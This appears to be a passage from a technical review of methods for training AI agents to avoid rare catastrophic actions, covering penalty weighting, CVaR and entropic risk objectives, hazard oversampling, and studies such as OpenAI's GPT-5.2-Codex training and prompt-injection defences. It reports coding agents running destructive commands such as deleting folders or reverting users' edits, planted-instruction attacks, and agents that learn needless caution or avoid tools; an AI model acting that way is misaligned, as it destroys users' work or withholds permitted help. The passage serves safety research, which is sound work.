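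Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that adding rewards before standardising them changes every weight the developer chose. A penalty's effective weight becomes its chosen weight times the penalty's standard deviation, divided by the combined reward's standard deviation. They compared this approach with standardising each reward separately before adding, by training a vision-language model to drive in simulation. With fixed weights adjusted to the model's weaknesses, the overall driving score on real scenes was 0.463 when they added first and 0.623 when they standardised first. Both scores were below the 0.651 the model had scored before reinforcement learning.

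Weights that adapted during training worked better, with scores of 0.743 and 0.774. An adaptive weight rises while the violation rate is above a target and falls while it is below. The targets were 1%, a rate that a developer can measure fairly quickly. For a one-in-a-million catastrophe, nearly every batch would contain no violations, so the weight would drift down for a long time and then jump after a single event.

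Separate normalisation still cancels $C$, so the only violation in a group gets the same safety advantage whether it is minor or catastrophic. Developers can raise $\lambda$ to make up for rarity, but this brings back the noise. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) proposes a separate advantage for failed tool calls. Because failed tool calls are common, this advantage can distinguish between attempts even when all of them succeed at the task.

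Changing the weights doesn't always change behaviour as intended either. When Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often the model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. The equivalent for safety is to give the task reward only if the agent avoids every hazard. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward of this kind for computer-use agents.

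### Experiments with the size of the penalty

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) ran the experiment closest to the deletions of July 2026. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where an agent runs real shell commands in isolated containers. A fixed set of rules flagged destructive commands, such as deleting a folder or dropping a database, and the penalty applied to the command responsible. They normalised the penalty separately from the task reward. Over five runs, the agents averaged 0.66 violations per episode with the penalty and 3.71 without it. Task success was about 10% and 12% respectively, a difference within the noise. This is good evidence that a penalty can reduce destructive commands, but Li and Shi did not vary the penalty's size, and the violations were common.

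Other researchers varied the penalty weight. *Privacy-R1* (2025) trained agents that can call on outside models but should avoid leaking private information to them. Raising the weight from 1 to 20 reduced leakage from 15.5% to 1.2%, but it also lowered answer quality because the agents relied more on a weaker local model. *TherapyGym* (2026) tested weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 on a therapy chatbot. The violation rate was 0.43 with no penalty and 0.13 with a weight of 0.1, but weights of 0.2 and 1 often destabilised training.

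In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which also concerns chat models, a fixed penalty weight of 30 moved all the tested outputs into the safe range, including responses to prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards, but it made many answers less helpful. With a weight that varied between 3 and 10, many responses to those prompts remained unsafe. *SafeDojo* (2026) found a smaller trade-off in a simulated robot. Replacing an adaptive penalty weight with a fixed one raised task success from 60% to 68% but lowered the share of attempts that were both successful and safe from 48% to 46%.

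These results show that the penalty weight matters when violations are common enough in training to be compared with safe behaviour, but not that a larger weight can replace missing examples.

Heavy penalties can also teach an agent to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong early penalties on tool use can make agents avoid tools, and in *RLNVR* (2025) a model facing several penalties at once learned to repeat simple text. To avoid this, Li and Shi recommend keeping the task reward, penalising specific harmful actions and rewarding the safe alternative. Their penalised TerminalBench agents took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with 4 without the penalty, but still rarely finished the task.

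## Does training on the worst outcomes help?

Risk-averse reinforcement learning trains the agent to improve the average of its worst results, rather than increasing the penalty for a catastrophe. Further gains in rollouts that already go well don't count toward this objective. Investors have long measured risk in a similar way, because a fund with a good average return can still ruin its owners in one bad year.

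### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Suppose an agent makes twenty attempts and earns these total rewards, or returns, sorted from worst to best:

−40, −4, 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10

The −40 comes from a rollout in which the agent deleted something valuable. The mean is 4.

Value at risk (VaR) is the return at the edge of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, and conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the outcomes up to that edge:

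$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)=\inf\{z: P(R\le z)\ge\alpha\},\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\mathbb{E}\left[R\mid R\le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)\right].$$

With $\alpha=20\%$, the tail is the worst four rollouts. The VaR is the fourth-worst return, 1, and the CVaR is (−40 − 4 + 0 + 1)/4 = −10.75. If the deletion had scored −4,000 instead of −40, the VaR would still be 1, but the CVaR would be about −1,001. Safety papers often apply these definitions to costs, where the worst outcomes are the largest values, and some write 95% for what is 5% here.

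When many returns tie at the threshold, the average above can include more than the worst fraction $\alpha$. The mathematicians Rockafellar and Uryasev gave a form in 2000 that avoids this:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\eta-R)_+\right]\right\}.$$

Here $(\eta-R)_+$ is the amount by which a return falls short of $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't. With $\alpha=10\%$, setting $\eta$ to −10 gives −25, setting it to −4 gives −22, and setting it to 1 gives −22.5. The maximum is −22, the average of −40 and −4. This form is convenient for training because an algorithm can adjust $\eta$ by gradient steps along with the agent's weights, without sorting rollouts.

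| $\alpha$ | Rollouts in the tail | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 50% | 10 | 7 | −1 |
| 20% | 4 | 1 | −10.75 |
| 10% | 2 | −4 | −22 |
| 5% | 1 | −40 | −40 |

CVaR equals the expected return at $\alpha=100\%$ and approaches the strict worst case, the lowest possible return, as $\alpha$ approaches zero. The strict worst case is a poor objective for a language model because it doesn't depend on how likely that return is. A language model gives every action some probability, so a careful agent and a careless one have the same worst case, such as a deleted database.

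### The exponential criterion

CVaR has a sharp cutoff: a rollout is either in the tail or out of it. A smooth alternative is the exponential criterion,

$$J_\beta=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

where a negative $\beta$ makes the agent risk-averse. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) derives its policy gradient, which is the ordinary one with each return $R$ replaced by $e^{\beta R}/\beta$. The criterion therefore bends the reward, so that a fall from −30 to −40 matters far more than a fall from 10 to 0.

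The entropic risk measure, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]$, ranks policies in the same order but has the same units as the return. It approaches the ordinary expected return as $\beta$ approaches zero. According to *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (2019), standard algorithms such as PPO, a policy-gradient method, can optimise it directly. For the twenty returns above, it is 3.3 at $\beta=-0.01$, −11.9 at $\beta=-0.1$ and −37.0 at $\beta=-1$.

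Every rollout contributes, but the worst can easily outweigh the rest. At $\beta=-0.1$, the single return of −40 supplies 83% of the sum inside the expectation. A return of −400 would contribute $e^{40}$, or about $2.4\times10^{17}$. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) warns that gradients proportional to the exponentiated return can make training numerically unstable. The criterion also shares the main weakness of a large penalty, since it rescales the rollouts already in a batch without adding any catastrophes.

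### The gradient of CVaR

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, worked out how to train an agent on CVaR. Let $f(r)$ be the probability density of the return and $v$ the VaR. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{v} r\,f(r)\,dr,\qquad\text{where}\qquad \int_{-\infty}^{v} f(r)\,dr=\alpha.$$

A small change in the agent's weights changes how likely each bad return is. It also moves the threshold $v$, because the tail must still hold exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Differentiating the second equation gives the size of that movement:

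$$f(v)\,\nabla v=-\int_{-\infty}^{v}\nabla f(r)\,dr.$$

Substituting this into the derivative of the first equation gives

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{v}(r-v)\,\nabla f(r)\,dr.$$

The same logarithm trick that produces the ordinary policy gradient then turns this into an average over rollouts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\left[(R(\tau)-v)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;\middle|\;R(\tau)\le v\right].$$

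This is the ordinary policy gradient, averaged over only the tail and with the VaR as its baseline. Unlike in ordinary training, the baseline can't be chosen freely. Tamar and colleagues give an example in which leaving it out makes the error arbitrarily large.

In practice, the algorithm sorts $N$ rollouts, keeps the worst $\alpha N$ and uses the highest return among them to estimate $v$. With the twenty returns and $\alpha=20\%$, the four worst rollouts get weights of −41, −5, −1 and 0, and the other sixteen contribute nothing. No weight is positive, so training makes the actions in bad rollouts less likely but never directly reinforces good actions.

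The average covers only $\alpha N$ rollouts, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha$, as Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) also note in *BCPPO*. At $\alpha=5\%$, reaching the same precision takes about twenty times as many rollouts.

Tamar and colleagues tested the method on the video game Tetris, training on the worst 5% of 1,000 games per update ($\alpha=5\%$). The agent's average score fell somewhat, but it did better in its worst games, mainly by avoiding deep gaps in the board, which can lead to high scores but are risky. A harder test used 200 games per update and $\alpha=1\%$, which left only two games per update to learn from. In that test, sampling bad games more often and correcting for this with importance weights made training more than twice as fast.

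### Twenty times the weight, but no more examples

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 rollouts per update with $\alpha=5\%$, and the agent causes a catastrophe in 1 rollout out of 10,000. All catastrophes score badly enough to fall in the tail, so their share of it is 0.0001/0.05, or 1 in 500. That is twenty times their share of all rollouts, but the batch contains no more of them than before:

| $\alpha$ | Rollouts kept out of 1,000 | Catastrophes' share of the tail | Expected catastrophes in the batch |
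|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 50 | 1 in 500 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |

About 90% of batches contain no catastrophe, so their fifty worst rollouts are ordinary failures, such as programs that crash or tasks that run out of time. Training on them may make the agent more reliable, but it teaches the agent nothing directly about deleting databases. The developer would have to set $\alpha$ to 1 in 10,000 for the tail to contain only catastrophes, and would then need 10,000 rollouts to keep one for training.

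When a catastrophe turns up, CVaR has much the same effect as a penalty twenty times larger. Like a larger penalty, it leaves the typical relative error unchanged, at about 320% in this example. CVaR gives ordinary failures in the tail the same boost, so how much a catastrophe counts relative to a failed test still depends on the size of the penalty.

The problem is worse with pass-or-fail rewards. If the agent fails 30% of its tasks and every failure scores 0, the 5% threshold is also 0. Ordinary failures then get a weight of 0 − 0 = 0 and successes lie outside the tail, so the agent learns nothing from nine batches out of ten.

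### Easing in the risk level

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues studied this kind of stall in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and called it "blindness to success". In their Guarded Maze, the agent loses a point per step, up to 32, and earns 16 for reaching the goal. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. This route has a better average return than the long one but a worse CVaR.

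Standard CVaR training with $\alpha=5\%$ never learned the long route. Each update used the worst 20 of 400 episodes. At times half the episodes took the long route, but none of them was ever among the worst 20. In most updates, the agent had wandered until time ran out in all of the worst episodes, scoring −32 each time, so the scores tied and the gradient was zero. Greenberg and colleagues proved that if a quarter of episodes tie at the bottom, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. A larger batch doesn't help, and starting from an agent that had been through ordinary training didn't help either.

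They combined two remedies. The first is to lower the risk level gradually. Training starts with $\alpha=100\%$, so that the agent learns from successes too, and $\alpha$ falls steadily to the target over the first 80% of training. The second is a separate sampler that learns which environment settings lead to bad returns, such as a guard being present, and draws them more often. Importance weights correct for the changed proportions, and a fifth of each batch still comes from the original conditions.

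The agent learned the long route only when training combined easing with harder conditions. With easing alone, it learned the short route, because early training favoured the average outcome. It still missed the long route when trained only with harder conditions.

The combination also worked in a driving simulation, where the agent follows an erratic car that occasionally brakes hard. With $\alpha=1\%$, the combination reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the other methods and avoided the rare accidents that still happened under ordinary training. Standard CVaR training did worse there than ordinary training, even when measured by CVaR. In a third test, the agent had to rent enough servers to handle sudden peaks in demand. Standard CVaR training kept eight servers running at all times, whereas the combined method kept five and added more as needed.

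These results are encouraging, but the dangerous events were fairly common. Hard braking made up 0.2% of the lead car's actions, which means it occurred in about 4% of episodes. The method also requires the developer to control the relevant conditions and know roughly which ones might matter. For example, a developer could vary how often a path variable is empty. That would help when the dangerous state is rare, but not when the agent rarely takes the dangerous action in that state, which requires another method, such as a learned sampler of bad outputs.

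### Risk-averse language models

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) was the first work to apply CVaR to fine-tuning language models. It used GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, both now very old, and trained them to continue a piece of text. One task was to complete film reviews in a positive tone, and two others were to complete passages, some of them abusive, without being toxic. Automatic classifiers scored the results.

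RA-RLHF adds risk aversion to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chat models on people's preferences. It begins with supervised training on positive or non-toxic text, so that the model can already produce good completions when reinforcement learning starts. Reinforcement learning then uses whole batches for a while before gradually narrowing to the worst-scoring part of each batch, as Greenberg and colleagues also do.

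With GPT-2, the risk-averse model scored better than ordinary RLHF on the film reviews and on one of the toxicity tasks, with the largest lead on the most negative prompts. In four examples from Chaudhary and colleagues, the ordinary model's completions scored between −3.47 and −1.50, and the risk-averse model's between +0.29 and +1.36. High-scoring text didn't always make sense: after a prompt that described a film as awful and its plot as stupid, the risk-averse model wrote that the acting was fantastic.

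The tail in this experiment consisted largely of nasty prompts, which are plentiful in the datasets. The result therefore shows that a model can improve on its hardest inputs when it trains on many of them, which is much easier than preventing a rare action on an ordinary input.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) makes the risk level $\alpha$ adjustable after training. Earlier methods fix $\alpha$ in advance, so a developer who wants several levels of caution has to train several models. Here, one model receives $\alpha$ as an input along with the prompt. During training, the algorithm draws a different $\alpha$ for each prompt and samples several responses. A second network predicts the threshold $\eta$ in the Rockafellar-Uryasev form, and gradient steps update both networks.

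The experiments used Pythia models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The adjustable model performed about as well as separate models trained for each risk level, and it also worked at levels between those used in training. Letting $\alpha$ alter some of the model's weights gave more reliable control than stating it in the prompt. A similar agent could perhaps run cautiously on a production server and more freely in a sandbox, although these experiments covered only single written responses.

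Chaudhary and colleagues define the tail as the worst results across a whole batch, which mostly selects difficult prompts. Liu and colleagues instead use the worst responses to each prompt, which is closer to the problem of an agent that usually handles a task well but occasionally ruins it. But this requires many attempts at each task. With eight attempts and $\alpha=5\%$, the tail holds less than half an attempt. A learned threshold can pool information across tasks, but it can't provide examples of catastrophes that were never sampled.

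### A case in which CVaR weighting did worse

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) tested CVaR weighting on agents that defend a simulated company network. Five agents work together for 500 steps, isolating and restoring machines while a scripted attacker spreads. The paper counted an episode as catastrophic if the average alert level exceeded a threshold meant to indicate that many machines had been compromised.

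With CVaR weighting, 9.0% of episodes were catastrophic, compared with 1.5% for a similar method without it. Even the average return over the worst 10% of episodes, which the weighting is meant to improve, was lower (−6,509 against −6,226). Silva attributes this to training that was too short to give the agents a wide enough variety of episodes for CVaR to reweight.

This is plausible, because the CVaR agents had learned very little. Agents that chose actions at random had a catastrophe rate of 10.7% and almost the same average return as the CVaR agents. The weighting used only the worst tenth of the episodes in each batch, which is a single episode if the batch has fewer than twenty. The whole run had only 100 episodes.

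The comparison is weak evidence against CVaR in general. Each method had only one training run, and the method without CVaR had twice as many episodes (3 catastrophes in 200, against 9 in 100 with CVaR). Silva also multiplied the ordinary advantages in the worst episodes by a weight and did not use the VaR as the baseline, so this was not the gradient that Tamar and colleagues derived. The catastrophe rate is a doubtful measure too, since it was zero for agents that did nothing. The result does show that discarding most of a small amount of experience can leave an agent barely trained.

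### When the tail can be controlled at all

Even long training runs may not make the worst episodes safe. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) examined simulated robots with a safety budget of 25 cost points per episode. Most methods apply such a budget to the average cost, which can hide episodes that go far over it. If 90 out of 100 episodes have zero cost and the other ten have a cost of 100 each, the average is only 10, but the worst tenth averages four times the budget.

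Five standard algorithms were tested on three tasks in which a robot has to reach goals among hazards. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. One algorithm had an average cost of 19 on one task, which was within the budget, but the average over its worst 10% of episodes was 139.

They then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on these navigation tasks, including some that target CVaR directly. All four failed because, as the constraints tightened, the robots almost stopped completing the task, yet the cost of the worst tenth stayed far above the budget. For walking and running robots with a speed limit, however, several methods made the tail safe on the two tasks where it had been worst, without ruining performance. One of these was an ordinary average-cost method with a stricter budget.

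Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent's worst outcomes can be controlled when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. The running robots often did this, but the navigating robots' safe episodes either achieved little or were too rare. This fits the Guarded Maze, where the agent had to learn from its successes before it could become cautious.

Coding agents may have an easier problem, because checking a path before deleting a folder rarely stops them from finishing the task. But Tetteh and Fleming's tail was a tenth of all episodes, so they could measure it with 100 test episodes. Their results don't show whether an agent can control a tail of one in a million episodes.

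Some methods try to avoid the noise of a small tail by predicting costs. Hou and colleagues train five networks to predict future cost and penalise actions on which the networks disagree, since disagreement often means that the training data are thin. Over 175 runs on five simulated robot tasks, no competing method had both a higher average return and a lower CVaR of cost on any task. Hou and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't prove an action is safe. If no rollout has included a deletion, all five networks may wrongly predict that a deletion has zero cost.

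### Limiting tail risk at run time

Developers can also apply a tail measure while the agent works, without training it. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, November 2026) describes such a method for language-model agents. At each step, the method samples several possible outcomes of the agent's proposed action and scores their danger using fixed rules and a separate model. It then averages the scores, giving extra weight to the worst ones, and compares the result with a risk budget for the whole task. A risky early step therefore leaves less room for risk later.

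Pan and colleagues tested it against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent to follow. With Llama3-70B, it cut the success rate of attacks placed directly in the prompt from 87.75% without a defence to 43.5%, and the success rate of indirect attacks from 45.5% to 13.95%. The agent also did slightly better on its tasks without attacks. With Qwen2-72B, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 94.5% to 48.35%, but indirect attacks succeeded 17.05% of the time, hardly better than the 17.5% with a simpler defence.

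Attacks that succeed this often are a very different problem from rare accidents during innocent work. A few samples will also rarely include a 1-in-10,000 outcome, so the method is most useful when the danger is already visible in the proposed command.

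## Can dangerous situations be shown more often without distorting what the agent learns?

Tail-based training gives more weight to the worst rollouts in a batch, but this doesn't help if none of them contains a hazard. Developers choose the practice tasks, so they can add dangerous situations to the batch. Doing so addresses state rarity but does little about action rarity, because the agent meets the dangerous situation more often but still chooses what to do in it.

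### One hazard in ten tasks

Suppose 1 in 10,000 user tasks contains a particular hazard, such as an empty path variable before a cleanup step. At that rate, a training batch of 1,000 tasks contains 0.1 hazard tasks on average. If the developer raises the rate in training to 1 in 10, the average becomes 100.

Importance weights can restore the original proportions. Each weight is the share of such tasks in real use divided by their share in training:

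$$w_{\text{hazard}}=\frac{0.0001}{0.1}=0.001,\qquad w_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{0.9999}{0.9}\approx 1.11.$$

The 100 hazard rollouts together count as 0.1 of a rollout, and the 900 ordinary ones count as 999.9. This weighting keeps the average that training optimizes the same but makes the estimate of it less noisy. Suppose the agent takes the harmful action in 1 of 100 hazard tasks, which again makes a catastrophe a one-in-a-million event in real use. With the original proportions, estimating the average penalty from 1,000 rollouts gives a typical error of about 3,200% of the true value. With the hazard in a tenth of the tasks, the batch contains one catastrophe on average and the error falls to about 100%. Reaching that error with the original proportions would take a million rollouts. However, the ordinary tasks lose a tenth of their rollouts, which makes their estimates about 5% noisier.

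These weights are much more stable than weights on actions. The developer changes only how often each task is drawn, and the agent then follows its own policy, so each rollout has a single ratio instead of a product of hundreds. In group-relative training, the weight has to multiply the advantages, because group normalisation would cancel a weight on the rewards, just as it cancels a larger penalty.

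Corrected oversampling doesn't make learning faster on average, because the correction keeps the average gradient the same. In the softmax example, with a penalty of 1, halving the probability of the harmful action still takes a million units of training. But a larger penalty is now more useful, because it multiplies a far less noisy estimate.

### Letting the algorithm choose the rate

In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) studied events that occur regardless of the agent's actions, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. At each step the event has a small, known probability $\varepsilon$, which a simulator can replace with a higher one, $\hat\varepsilon$. The correction weight is $\varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon$ when the event happens and $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon)$ when it doesn't.

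Their algorithm starts with $\hat\varepsilon=1/2$ and keeps running averages of the rare event's contribution to the expected return, $T$, and the contribution of everything else, $U$. After each step it sets $\hat\varepsilon$ to $|T|/(|T|+|U|)$, within limits that keep both kinds of outcome possible. The simulator therefore generates a rare event often if it would greatly reduce the return, but not if it is harmless.

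Frank and colleagues tested this on a simulated telecommunications network that linked ten cities. Each link failed about once every four years, and the algorithm raised the rate to about once every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, whereas the standard method's estimate was much noisier and took far longer to reach the same figure. The experiment only estimated how well a fixed policy would do and did not train a better one.

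Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, extended the idea to training. Their method, off-environment reinforcement learning, improves the agent and the proposal together:

1. Draw the conditions, such as the wind, from the proposal and run the agent.
2. Compute the policy gradient and multiply it by the probability of those conditions in reality divided by their probability under the proposal.
3. Update the agent with this weighted gradient.
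4. Adjust the proposal so that future gradient estimates scatter less.
5. Repeat with the new agent and the new proposal.

The fourth step moves towards drawing each event in proportion to its real probability times the typical size of its gradient. For one rare event with probability $p$, the least noisy rate is

$$q^*=\frac{p\,g_{\text{rare}}}{p\,g_{\text{rare}}+(1-p)\,g_{\text{normal}}},$$

where $g$ is the root-mean-square size of the gradient in each case. By this formula, showing a one-in-10,000 hazard in a tenth of the tasks is the best choice when its gradients are about 1,100 times as large as ordinary ones.

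Ciosek and Whiteson tried the method on mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In 1% of episodes, the hill was in a different place and every penalty was a thousand times larger. If gradients grow in proportion to penalties, the formula gives a rate of 91% for these rare episodes during training. The algorithm settled on about 80% when the agent could see that the rare event was happening, and about 90% when it couldn't. Ordinary training improved the agent's driving in normal episodes but barely reduced its average penalty, because nearly all of that penalty came from the rare episodes.

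According to *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2018), *OFFER* needs a full model of the environment's probabilities to compute the weights, and the least noisy proposal is not necessarily the best one for learning. A developer who changes only the mix of tasks needs to know only the hazard's share in real use. That share may be hard to find out for a coding agent, and if the developer's estimate is ten times too low, the weight will also be ten times too low.

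*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) simulates a phone network that runs computing jobs for a moving user on nearby servers. The agent decides where to put the user's service and whether to store a backup on another server. There is a 1% chance of a server failure at each time step. In one setting, a failure without a usable backup carries a penalty of 4,000, compared with 2 to 10 for delays. Going without a backup therefore adds an average penalty of 40 per step, so storing one is usually worthwhile even at the true failure rate, but ordinary training can miss this.

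Siew and colleagues used Frank and colleagues' rule to oversample failures and corrected for this with the same weights. In a version with nine servers and costlier failures, the agent's learned estimate of total cost was about 15 with a backup on a different server, 75 with no backup, and 81 with a backup on the same server, which is useless if that server fails. In a simpler version, where backups could go in only one place, the agent had higher storage costs in normal times but a lower average cost than the standard agent at the true failure rate. The standard agent never learned a clear policy and kept moving the service unnecessarily. These failures were common compared with database deletions, and Siew and colleagues knew their exact rate.

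### Leaving out the correction

Many developers simply add dangerous tasks and train on the resulting mix. In the example above, each hazard then counts 1,000 times as much as in real use. Halving the probability of the harmful action takes 1,000 units of training instead of a million, even with a penalty of 1.

Dropping the correction in effect raises the penalty, so it is defensible if the developer would accept the larger penalty. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder and can't tell whether it holds the only copy of some data. The penalty is 0.01 for asking the user and 10 for deleting the only copy. At the real rate of 1 in 10,000, deleting without asking has an expected penalty of 0.001, so asking isn't worth it. At the training rate of 1 in 10, the expected penalty is 1, so the agent learns to ask every time. Users would find this tiresome, and by the developer's own numbers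 it would be a mistake. But if the developer thinks the true harm is closer to 10,000 than to 10, asking every time is correct, and the uncorrected mix makes up for a penalty that was too small.

The distortion largely disappears if the agent can see the hazard. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the reason in terms of Bayes' rule. Let $\theta$ be a hidden fact about the task and $\tau$ what the agent has observed so far. Then

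$$P(\theta\mid\tau)\propto P(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta).$$

Oversampling changes $P(\theta)$, the probability of each value of $\theta$ before the agent observes anything. If the observations fit only one value of $\theta$, the agent is certain of it whatever $P(\theta)$ was, so the best action is the same in training and in use. An agent that can read the empty path variable can learn to stop for it and still delete freely when the path is correct. If the observations don't reveal the hazard, the agent has to act on how common the hazard seemed in training. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that trains on too many icy roads and then drives slowly in fine weather. The argument assumes the agent finds the best policy for every situation. A real model shares its weights across situations, so learning caution in one can still make it more cautious in others.

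One experiment tested this by comparing three methods in a racing simulation with black ice that the car couldn't see. In realistic conditions, about 6% of the road was icy. The first method picked the tracks from which the agent seemed to have most to learn, without correction. The second picked tracks the same way but added a correction. At each step, a second simulator started from the car's exact position and redrew the unseen ice at a realistic rate, given what the car had met so far, and the agent learned from the outcome there. The third method picked tracks only by their shape and left the ice at its natural rate.

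| Training method | Score with realistic ice | Score with 40% ice |
|---|---|---|
| Random tracks | 581 | 95 |
| Chosen tracks, no correction | 543 | 43 |
| Chosen tracks, natural ice | 618 | 75 |
| Chosen tracks and ice, corrected | 616 | 195 |

The corrected agent did far better on icy roads and no worse in realistic conditions, which is good evidence that oversampling need not distort ordinary behaviour. However, the experiment did not produce the overcautious driver. The uncorrected method showed the agent less ice than random selection did, because its measure of what was worth learning favoured ice-free tracks. A developer who wants more hazards in training should therefore select for them directly and check that they appear. The correction also relied on a perfect simulator and on knowing the real distribution of ice, and developers have neither advantage for most of what a coding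 agent does.

### A simulated user who interferes

OpenAI used scenario oversampling in a commercial coding agent, GPT-5.2-Codex. Its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (18 December 2025) warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead an agent to run commands that destroy work. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during a task. An agent that finds unexpected changes in its files may try to restore the version it last saw, erasing the user's work.

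No user is present in ordinary practice runs, so the agent may never encounter edits that conflict with its own. OpenAI had a second model play the user and make conflicting edits during reinforcement learning. The agent received a positive reward if it finished the rollout without reverting them.

This was a good candidate for the method because the hazard was visible and the harmful response was common once the situation arose. On OpenAI's new test of destructive actions, the earlier models failed in a quarter to a third of cases. If an agent in training fails a quarter of the time, about 90% of groups of eight attempts will contain both safe and harmful behaviour to compare. As a side effect, the agent may leave faulty code in place because it can't tell who wrote it, and a test of destructive actions would not reveal this.

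The test measures how well a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions:

| Model | Avoidance score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |

The last step, from 0.75 to 0.76, is too small to mean much by itself. OpenAI gave neither the number of test cases nor a margin of error. If each model was tested on $n$ independent cases, the standard error of the difference would be about $0.61/\sqrt{n}$. With 1,000 cases that is 0.019, nearly twice the observed rise. Distinguishing a rise of 0.01 from chance at the usual 95% level would take about 14,000 cases per model, though fewer might be enough if both models were tested on the same cases. Distinguishing the total rise of 0.10 over four models from chance would take only about 160 cases per model.

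Even a precise measurement would not show that the simulated user caused the improvement, because the models differ in many other ways and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the same model trained without the intervention. The addendum doesn't state whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had similar training. If it did, the small rise may mean only that the new model had little left to learn from it. The overall score could also combine a larger gain on conflicting edits with a loss on other kinds of cases.

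The scores also don't measure how often the model fails in real use. A score of 0.76 means that the model failed about a quarter of a set of difficult cases, and most real sessions contain no such cases. The home-folder deletions of July 2026 had a different trigger. A developer can oversample only hazards that somebody has already thought of or noticed.

### Adding hazards to ordinary computer tasks

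The September 2026 study by Kang and colleagues produced dangerous tasks more systematically. Their agents operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. An automated pipeline first creates an ordinary task, such as filling in a spreadsheet, along with a program that checks the result. It then adds a hazard without changing the goal or the checking program. The hazards are deceptive pop-ups, on-screen text posing as instructions, imitation websites, login details that the agent has no reason to use, and notes containing malicious commands. In the tasks with malicious notes, harmless stand-ins replace the destructive tools and record any attempt to use them.

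A detector checks for the forbidden event after every action, since an agent could trigger a hazard and then restore everything before the task ends. Because the reward requires both finishing the task and avoiding the hazard, the agent gains nothing by giving up on a task it could have finished safely. Pairing each dangerous task with its harmless original also discourages needless caution, because the two differ only in the hazard.

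Kang and colleagues used the detector to select demonstrations for supervised training, not to reward the agent. They kept 460 rollouts from 914 hazard tasks, choosing those in which a stronger model recognised the danger and still finished the task. They added 2,199 successful ordinary rollouts and 81 refusals of requests that were harmful or could not be carried out safely, so about 17% of the mix showed hazards and 3% showed refusals. The later reinforcement learning used only ordinary tasks.

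The starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, completed 41.8% of tasks on OSWorld, a test of general computer use. It avoided harm in only 5% of cases on OS-BLIND, where harmless-looking instructions lead to harmful results. Supervised training on the full mix raised these figures to 49.7% and 66.3%. After reinforcement learning, they were 54.2% and 64.3%. The two-point fall in harm avoidance is six of the 300 test cases, which could easily be due to chance.

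Changing the supervised mix, with the same number of training steps, had a surprising effect:

| Training data | Task success | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary and hazard tasks | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |

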